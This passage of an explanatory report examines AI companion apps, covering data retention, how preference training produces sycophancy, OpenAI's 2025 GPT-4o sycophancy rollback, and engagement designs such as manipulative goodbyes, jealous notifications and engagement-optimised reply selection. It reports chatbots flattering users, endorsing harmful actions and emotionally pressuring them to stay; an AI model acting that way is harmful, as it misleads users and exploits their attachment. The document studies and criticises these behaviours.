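Memory also makes it harder to leave. According to Cave, Nomi forms its first Mind Map after about 500 messages, so someone who sends 20 a day would need almost a month to reach that point with a new companion. Luka tells users that Replika becomes more personal the longer they use it. Even if Luka doesn't improve Replika, each conversation adds to the history that a rival app lacks, so the rival has to be enough better in other ways to make up for it.

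A Replika user who wants to start over with a new companion has to delete their account, which permanently erases the character, chat history, memories and levels earned. They can't transfer items bought in the store to the new account.

Leaving a companion is hard partly because one that knows Lena's story is more useful than one that doesn't, and partly because of how the apps are designed. If users could take their memories with them, they would keep that benefit and find it much easier to switch. Replika's *Privacy Policy* gives some users a right to a copy of their data, depending on where they live. A patient user could also retype the visible memories into Kindroid, but not the hidden layer of memory or the way Replika's model played the character.

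Leaving a chat may not end the contact either. One user in the posts that Azam and colleagues collected had cleared and archived a chat and turned off its "away messages", but on most days still got notifications in which the bot tried to start a conversation. Another user, who wrote "I'm very addicted, mind you", was ready to quit if the app required an identity document.

### Who holds the record

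The memories that help a companion respond well are also a record of the user's private life. Luka keeps Replika's memories and diary for as long as the account exists and deletes them within 60 days of its closure. It keeps text messages for 24 months. In an undated help page, *Is the chat history infinite?*, Luka tells users that they can scroll back only four months but that the companion "retains everything it has learned". If both the 24-month and four-month limits are current, Luka holds up to 20 months of messages that the user can no longer read in the app.

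Luka promises not to use conversations for advertising. After taking steps to remove identifying details, it sends parts of them to outside companies whose models write some of the replies. Its contracts forbid those companies to train models on this data. If Luka is sold or goes bankrupt, it may share users' data with the buyer.

Azam and colleagues argue that privacy in these apps changes during the relationship. People accept the terms on the first day, before they have confided anything, and the record becomes sensitive later. One user compared stored memories to "having surveillance in my home". Another refused to link an email account because a companion "doesn't need access to everything" in it. Replika now invites users to connect other apps so that it can "show up at the right moments", which would give it information that users did not choose to tell it.

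The note about Lena breaks two of Luka's rules, because Luka asks users in its policy not to share health information and forbids them to share other people's personal data. Yet *Profile Information*, another Replika help page, tells users that the companion will usually remember "the friends or family you mention". Brigham and colleagues count this kind of mismatch between what users expect and what a company does with their data among the privacy risks of companion apps. Luka could reduce the conflict by having the app ask before it saves a note about someone else's health, or by letting such notes expire. Under its policy, the user is instead supposed to make sure that Lena receives notice of the privacy policy and to tell Luka immediately that she was mentioned.

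## Why companions agree with their users, and what agreement does to people

In March, the companion in the example contradicted its user, a worried sibling, by saying that a diet can't replace treatment for multiple sclerosis. Many chatbots would have agreed with the user. Badly extracted notes make sycophancy worse, but language models are sycophantic even without memory, and much of the cause is how companies train them.

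### How approval turns into agreement

After its initial training on a huge amount of text, a language model can continue a conversation but has no particular tendency to be helpful or polite. Most developers therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores any reply by how much people are likely to prefer it. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often.

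Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual mathematics of both steps. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two replies, the reward model assumes that

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns any number *z* into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the result approaches 100% as *a* rises further above *b*.

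In the second step, the developer looks for the highest average score but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model has never seen and scores unreliably. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum,

new probability of a reply = original probability × exp(*r*/β), rescaled

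where rescaling makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty, so differences in score count for more.

Suppose the user asks, "I was right to tell Lena about the diet, wasn't I?" and the model can either agree or correct her. Raters choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time. The sigmoid equals 0.6 when the gap between the two replies' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4055. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.4055/0.1), or about 58. A model that originally gave each reply half the time would then agree about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the correction.

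The next table repeats the calculation for other values, always starting from an even split.

| Raters who choose the agreeable reply | Agreeable replies with β = 1 | With β = 0.5 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the model matches the raters' preference. When the penalty is weaker, the model exaggerates that preference, whichever way it goes. If most raters preferred corrections, the same training would make the model less sycophantic.

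Rafailov and colleagues' method trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It aims at the same optimum as training with one, so it doesn't remove the problem.

### Do raters really favour agreement?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. The replies that endorsed the error scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

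They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. These reward models therefore usually favoured the truth, at least on questions with a known answer, but they failed often enough to teach a model to be sycophantic.

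The effect of training also depends on how confident the original model was. If it had agreed about the diet only once in 1,000 replies, the training in the example would raise that to about 5%, not 98%. A model that has learned a medical fact thoroughly is therefore fairly safe from being trained to agree with a user who gets it wrong. But companions presumably get many more questions like "Was I unfair to my sister?", which have no textbook answer for the model to be confident about.

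Raters may choose an agreeable reply because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, since that person already holds the belief. If they are right, an app that learns from its own users' ratings will become more sycophantic than one that pays outsiders to rate replies.

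They also propose correcting this by subtracting just enough from the score of agreeable replies to cancel the advantage. In the example, taking 0.41 off the agreeable reply's score would restore the even split. But the developer would need software that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, and in a family quarrel it is often unclear which beliefs are false.

All of this describes an ideal end point. Real training stops short of it and uses imperfect reward models, so the 98% figure illustrates the direction and possible size of the effect but is not a prediction for any particular model.

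### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

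The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. Users were rating replies to their own messages, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues distrust. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and because it changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

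OpenAI failed to catch the problem before launch. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, and none of its pre-launch tests checked for sycophancy. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users react well.

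### How newer models score

Newer models are much less sycophantic on their makers' own tests. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an entry in an online claim-checking log, records Anthropic's report that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, and OpenAI's report of a substantial improvement in GPT-5. Anthropic's assessment of the more recent Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but adds a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, since a model can also err in the other direction.

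These are relative scores on the companies' own tests, so they don't show how often a model will wrongly take a user's side. Results from outside tests are less favorable. GPT 5.1, which came out after the improvement OpenAI reported, still excused the user in 41% of the answers Jain and colleagues collected without any context. A model can also lose its good score once an app adds its own notes about the user, as Bensal and colleagues found with Sonnet 4.6.

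The broadest comparison with human advice is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on more than 11,000 questions and statements. On average, the models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, including forging a supervisor's signature.

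One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, according to The Decoder.

### What happens when a developer makes a model warmer

Companion apps need a character that seems warm, and training a model to be warm may also make it agree with users more, even if no rater rewards agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions about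 general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models answered 4 to 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the message also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to confirm a user's mistake.

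The researchers checked several other explanations. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a general loss of ability does not explain the extra errors. The warm models also refused harmful requests as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. The strongest evidence came from training three of the original models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. This suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the extra errors, although the two styles may have differed in other ways.

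A likely explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns warmth from their writing also learns to avoid contradiction. Giving a model written instructions to be warm, which is how many companions get their character, had a weaker and less consistent effect, but still lowered one model's performance by up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

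The test questions had clear answers, unlike most of what people discuss with a companion. Large companies may train their models more carefully, but makers of small companion apps probably use methods much like the ones tested. An app maker who buys an accurate model and makes it friendlier can't assume it will stay accurate, and the usual tests may not detect any loss.

### One conversation about a quarrel

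Cheng and colleagues also tested how agreement affects people, in three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts about a dispute. Reddit users had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had not. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit users. The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply's tone was warm and personal or neutral and machine-like. The second, with 801, varied whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI.

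In the third experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves. They also rated the adviser. The table shows how much the agreeing reply changed each average rating, on scales of about seven points.

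| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
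| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. Their average rating of their intention to return was 13% higher, but the researchers didn't measure how many people came back. A company that depends on renewals would still want that difference, even though the agreement that produced it made the chatbot less useful to anyone who was in the wrong.

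A friendly tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Believing that an AI had written the reply didn't change either of these, although people trusted the supposed AI less. So a label reminding users that they are talking to a machine would probably not protect them from its flattery. Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment agreement had a larger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. The agreeing replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain their effect.

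The main weakness is that the researchers compared agreement only with disapproval. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism chastening people rather than flattery changing them. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who saw no need to apologise may have been right.

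### Three weeks of agreement

Some of the same researchers addressed part of this problem in a second set of experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that presented several views without taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm people anyway, they removed any leftover validation from the neutral version's replies in a second step. Five studies had 3,075 participants in all. The effects below are given as *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

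The first study asked 228 people what support they would want in a personal situation, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They valued understanding and care (*d* = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (0.64) much more from a person. The source made no clear difference to how much they valued practical advice. In the second study, 391 people discussed a situation of their own with one of the chatbots. The sycophantic version made them feel more cared for (0.54) and more recognized (0.73), but no better informed. Care and recognition were also the kinds of support that people in the first study had valued more from a person.

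In the third study, 592 people each named the friend, relative or partner they would normally talk to about the problem. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make this person understand them (0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). These are small effects on expectations after a single chat. The researchers didn't observe the later conversations or check whether they took place.

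In the fourth study, 1,400 Americans were assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot, and 1,364 were included in the analysis. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and the chatbot kept no memory from one conversation to the next. At the end, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). The gap between their willingness to seek advice from friends and family and from the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller.

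Participants in the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them. They still felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but only by 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. A statistical analysis linked about 41% of the drop in satisfaction to this smaller gap. One plausible explanation is that friends and family stayed the same, but participants judged them against a higher standard.

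The satisfaction result is the more important of the two in the paper's title, but it is small, and the researchers had registered it in advance only as an exploratory measure. They chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so everyday chat might have less effect. The comparison with the neutral chatbot also can't show, on its own, that the sycophantic one left people less satisfied than using no AI would have.

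In a further experiment with 1,099 people, users of a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral one did after one conversation about a conflict, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who asked about guilt and amends, not blame. But they make it more likely that part of the earlier effect came from comparing the sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one.

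In the last study, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say that it understood them best, rather than that its advice was more useful. Nearly half preferred one of the other two, so some people do want less agreeable chatbots, but those who most need one may not choose it.

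### When validation helps, and when it stops helping

There are serious arguments for validation. Participants in the three-week study felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the others, and feeling heard has some value even when it doesn't solve the problem. Many people are too ashamed to tell anyone about a relapse or an abusive partner, and they may find it easier to first tell a chatbot that won't condemn them. Therapists also use validation. In dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people with very intense emotions, the therapist acknowledges that a feeling makes sense in the circumstances while also helping the patient to change.

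For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek affirming replies on purpose, and they argue against removing sycophancy altogether. Their evidence shows that people value these replies, but it doesn't establish that the replies make them better. One forum user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT kept the anxiety going by supplying illness statistics on request.

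A therapist can validate a feeling without endorsing the belief behind it or the plan that follows from it. A companion could truthfully validate the feelings of Lena's sibling by saying that it is natural to want to do something when a sister is ill. The case for validation doesn't justify adding that the diet will work or that Lena should stop her injections. That would be sycophantic, and Lena could suffer for it.

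The case for agreement is also weaker where a less risky approach would work nearly as well. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the neutral chatbot too, though less than by the sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot didn't improve emotional well-being in a lasting way compared with the neutral or challenging versions, and it didn't help people feel closer to anyone else. The comfort may even keep a user from having a conversation they needed, if they feel the matter is settled and never raise it with Lena.

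The hardest cases are people in distress, who have the most to gain from a kind reply. In the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, users' sadness also increased the warm models' errors the most. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. It is not yet known whether either method can preserve both.

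## How the apps keep people talking

Agreement makes a conversation pleasant, but companion apps use other features to bring users back and keep them talking longer. Researchers have documented many of these features in real products, but most of the experimental evidence concerns what a character writes when the user says goodbye.

### Messages the user didn't ask for

Companion apps usually send a notification when a user stops writing. Rauh and colleagues left each of their five apps alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, then reopened the app and wrote to the character. Some apps sent unprompted messages, and some characters expressed worry about the absence. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to stop them. People can also write to each other on Linky, and the notifications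 don't make clear whether a message comes from a person or a character, so someone may open the app believing that a stranger wants to meet them. Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for turning notifications on.

A notification can also continue an emotional scene. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 people from seven countries described romantic relationships with an AI begun between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. One woman was visiting her boyfriend in another city when her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. One notification read, "I could be better."

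Neither study measured whether notifications make people use an app more. A company could test this by turning notifications off for a random half of its users, so some companies probably already know the answer.

### Daily rewards, streaks and levels

Other features reward people for using the app every day. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. A streak, like the one Companion, Inc. advertises, puts more pressure on the user, because missing a day after a 90-day streak erases the whole count, not just a few coins. The longer the streak, the more the user loses by skipping a day.

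Replika, Linky and Paradot also assign a level to the user's relationship with the character. Certain actions raise the level and unlock features such as more "intimacy". Paradot users earn "relationship points", and Linky adds leaderboards and slot-machine games. Rauh and colleagues argue that such scoring contradicts the claim that these apps let people practise realistic social interaction. They tested the apps as new users, so they saw little of what the higher levels unlock, and they didn't study how levels affect users' behaviour.

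### Locked features

Locked features rely on the user's curiosity. For example, Rauh and colleagues could read memories in Paradot only after upgrading. Replika shows the character's avatar behind its subscription offers, and the character reacts happily when the user buys something for it. This could make turning down an offer feel like disappointing someone.

A limit on free messages can have a similar effect in the middle of a conversation. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend would get angry during arguments and block her. Her attempts to win him back used up the day's free messages, "and then you have to pay for more". The maker earns money from these quarrels, though her account doesn't show that it planned them. Neither study tested how much longer people stay because of a locked feature. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a chatbot hints that it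 has more to tell.

### Characters that need looking after

Machines prompted people to care for them before chatbots did. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) describes the Tamagotchi, a 1996 egg-shaped toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults knew it wasn't alive but looked after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle concluded that people respond to a machine's apparent needs even when they know it understands nothing.

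In companion apps, Rauh and colleagues counted 171 features or messages that made a character seem human. Of these, 61 implied that the character had feelings, desires or other internal states. Characters often expressed longing and vulnerability from the first conversation.

The interviews show how this can continue for months. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him and never accepted her answer. When a student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying and asked how it was, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He asked what had made it worry, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed fears.

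Some companions also made it hard to end the relationship. A woman who had planned to delete Replika after an exam said that its farewell "made me second-guess everything". A Character.AI character threatened to kill himself when another woman wanted to break up with him. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had created him, based on a character with a mental illness in a book the woman hadn't read. The threat may have come from that persona rather than from an attempt by Character.AI to keep her, but the company still decides what its characters may write.

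Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users". They propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's urge to build and care for relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Their interviews are good evidence of how this feels to users, but weaker evidence that companies designed it. Six of the 16 participants had relationships with general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok). A model trained on many love stories may act like a jealous partner without anyone having planned it. The sample is also too small to show how common such behaviour is, and it included people who had already posted publicly about their relationships.

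Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) report in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that Replika users have described similar guilt about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. They suggest that the lack of a natural ending makes this worse. Human friends can move away or lose touch, but a character remains available. One possible remedy they cite is later Tamagotchis, which grew up, found a partner and left without dying. It is unknown whether such an ending would comfort someone who had confided in a companion for two years.

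### What the apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, which found that about 11 to 20% of users explicitly said goodbye, depending on the data set. On some apps, more than half did so after longer conversations. A goodbye is valuable to a company because it shows that the user is about to leave but is still reading.

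De Freitas and colleagues tested five companion apps and Flourish, an app for mental health and wellness. A GPT model played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers classified them by hand.

On the five companion apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one tactic that the researchers considered emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish's replies used none, so a chatbot can evidently respond to a goodbye without such tactics. The conversations were short, so the replies can't have depended on a long relationship with the user.

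### What manipulative goodbyes do to people

The team then tested five of the six tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 participants talked for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. They then had to choose one of three farewells, and Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

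In another experiment, 1,137 Americans read a short exchange with an imaginary app that ended with one of these replies, then rated, among other things, whether they would consider giving up the app. The table combines these results with the audit of real apps.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to give up the app (0–100) |
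|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | Not applicable | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Suggests that it is too soon to leave | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
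| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares in the audit add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was the hint, in which Jessie accepted the goodbye but said there was "one more thing". News reports often repeat the study's figure of a 14-fold increase in engagement, which refers to the number of messages people sent after this hint. People who received the neutral goodbye sent almost none, so even a few messages were a large increase by comparison. People who received the hint stayed 82 seconds longer. That could add up over many evenings, but the experiment doesn't show that people came back more often or became more attached.

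The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of manipulation. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while most of the others were hard to leave unanswered. No group received a friendly question without any pressure, so some of the effect may come from giving people something to answer. Participants also left when the software told them to, not when they wanted to, which may have made it easier to keep them talking.

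To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity partly explained why the hint worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people wrote only for a short time, to object. One person responded to the description of being held back with "weirdo...". Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the increase. Guilt might matter more to someone who has used a companion for months, as several of Chen and Hiniker's participants had, than to someone who started talking to Jessie 15 minutes earlier.

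The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them and replied politely in 43%, for example by offering to talk again later. Much of what a company would record as extra engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave. Politeness helped keep them talking, even though they knew they were talking to a chatbot.

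A further experiment with 1,160 Americans found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to need much of a bond. Both are very short acquaintances, though, and the effect could be different after a year.

The tactics carry very different risks for companies. Claiming to need the user or describing physical restraint made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint had no clear effect on either, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore among the least likely to drive them away, at least judging by what people said about an imaginary app. De Freitas told Karpas that tactics people don't recognise as manipulation may be "particularly pernicious". Recognising them may help, since curiosity influences people less when they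 perceive an intention to manipulate them, according to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026).

### How a company can optimise for engagement

The farewell study doesn't explain where the manipulative replies come from. A company could have instructed the model to write them, or the model could have learned them from human writing. They could also come from a system that selects replies for engagement, even if nobody decided that the chatbot should manipulate people.

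Chatbots optimised for engagement have existed for years. Knox and colleagues note that Xiaoice's makers explicitly optimised it for this. Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, detailed its own method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The method uses a reward model, like the ones that companies train on people's approval, but this one learns from what users do after a reply instead of from raters' preferences.

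In the simplest version, a reply counts as a success if the user writes back and as a failure if they don't. The team also tried other signals, such as whether the user pressed the button for a different reply. They trained a small model on millions of replies to predict these outcomes, which made labelling cheap. But a reply that wishes the user good night and lets them go will usually be the last in the conversation, so it will count as a failure.

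The app then uses a method called best-of-N selection. The chatbot writes *N* candidate replies, the reward model gives each a score *R*, and the app shows the one with the highest score:

reply shown = the candidate *r* with the largest *R*(*r*)

The chatbot itself doesn't change. Suppose *N* is 4 and the user writes, "I should get some sleep." The candidates and their invented scores might look like this:

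| Candidate reply | Predicted chance that the user writes back |
|---|---|
| "Good night, sleep well." | 12% |
| "I hope tomorrow is easier." | 18% |
| "Did you ever hear back from Lena?" | 55% |
| "Wait, there's something I never told you." | 71% |

The app shows the last reply. Suppose the chatbot writes a hook like this in one of every ten candidates, and the hook always gets the highest score. With four candidates, the chance that the user sees a hook is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With 16, it rises to about 81%. Selection can therefore make hooks common in the replies users see, even though the model writes them only occasionally and nobody has instructed it to keep users from sleeping.

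Chai Research tested the method by giving some of its users a chatbot with a reward model and others the same chatbot without one. One comparison lasted 30 days and used three reward models, each trained to predict something different. The table shows the change relative to users whose chatbot had no reward model. Retention is the share of new users who were active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention |
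|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would raise that number to 13. In other tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

The model that prolonged conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention. A reply can keep someone in a conversation without giving them a reason to return. Similarly, some manipulative goodbyes in the farewell study kept people talking slightly longer but made them more inclined to leave the app. A company that depends on renewals therefore has a commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics, but less reason to avoid those that users don't mind.

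Chai Research also tried training on star ratings, which lengthened conversations by less than 10%. One problem was that 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Generating 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14% but made replies more expensive to produce. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. The company settled on four candidates as a compromise.

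The experiments used a small model from 2021, so the exact gains are a poor guide to current products. But they show that a company can optimise for engagement using information it already has. It is less certain that this leads to manipulative goodbyes. Chai had the lowest rate of these among the five companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, despite its published interest in engagement. Its methods may have changed by then, or selecting for engagement may have favoured other kinds of replies.

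### The companies' case and the limits of friendliness

Chai Research argues that people talk longer and come back more often when they find a chatbot captivating, so engagement measures their enjoyment. The retention results give this some support, since many people who return after a month presumably like something about the app. But people also return to habits they would prefer to give up, and enjoyment didn't explain why participants stayed after Jessie's manipulative goodbyes. The five companies whose apps Rauh and colleagues tested all have terms of service that imply users are liable for how the service works and for their own safety.

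It can be hard to say when friendliness becomes a tactic. Rauh and colleagues count a design as a "dark pattern" if it steers people's choices or the information they receive to benefit the designer at the user's expense. The designer's intent doesn't matter, so no one has to prove it, but applying the definition still requires judgement. Their annotators disagreed about 11 of the 89 patterns that didn't fit an established category, including a character's thanks after a purchase.

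The farewell study has the same problem. The researchers classified about a third of the manipulative replies as suggestions that the user was leaving too soon, but a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" Even if all of these replies were harmless, about a quarter of the replies on the five companion apps would still count as manipulative.

A companion's reply to a second goodbye is probably more revealing than its reply to the first. A friend may be sorry that someone has to go, but will accept it when they say again that they are tired. A companion that instead mentions a secret or claims to be lonely is prolonging the conversation at the expense of the user's sleep. The content of a question matters too. "How did the interview go?" follows up on something the user cares about, whereas several people in the interview study had companions that asked a question after almost every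 message, even when the conversation had naturally ended.

It isn't always clear whether a message is coaxing. When one participant left for school, ChatGPT told him to enjoy his day and added that it wanted to hear about it that evening. Chen and Hiniker count this as coaxing, but a good friend could have written the same thing, and one message isn't enough to tell the difference. A company could test whether such messages help users by giving a random group a companion that never asks them to come back, and checking after a few months whether they are worse off than other users.

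## How emotional dependence forms and how it is measured

A company has to decide how to measure dependence before it can check whether a companion leaves its users worse off. Hours of use aren't enough, because a translator may work with a chatbot all day and never think of it at the weekend, while someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes each evening may panic when the app is down. Researchers therefore rely mainly on questionnaires, but these don't all measure the same thing.

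### What the questionnaires ask

Some questionnaires come from research on addiction. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counted at least seven instruments for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. One is the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose 11 items cover preoccupation, loss of control and harm to daily life. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a similar scale with items about trying and failing to cut back.

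Others come from attachment theory, which describes how people seek closeness to someone who makes them feel safe and are distressed by separation. The simplest approach is to take a questionnaire about human partners and replace the partner with an AI. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead began by interviewing 52 people with emotional ties to a chatbot, 33 of whom described reacting badly when it was unavailable or lost its memory. They turned the interviews into a questionnaire and tested it on 673 Chinese users. One part measures "emotional realism", the sense that the AI really cares, which people can have even when they know it is a program.

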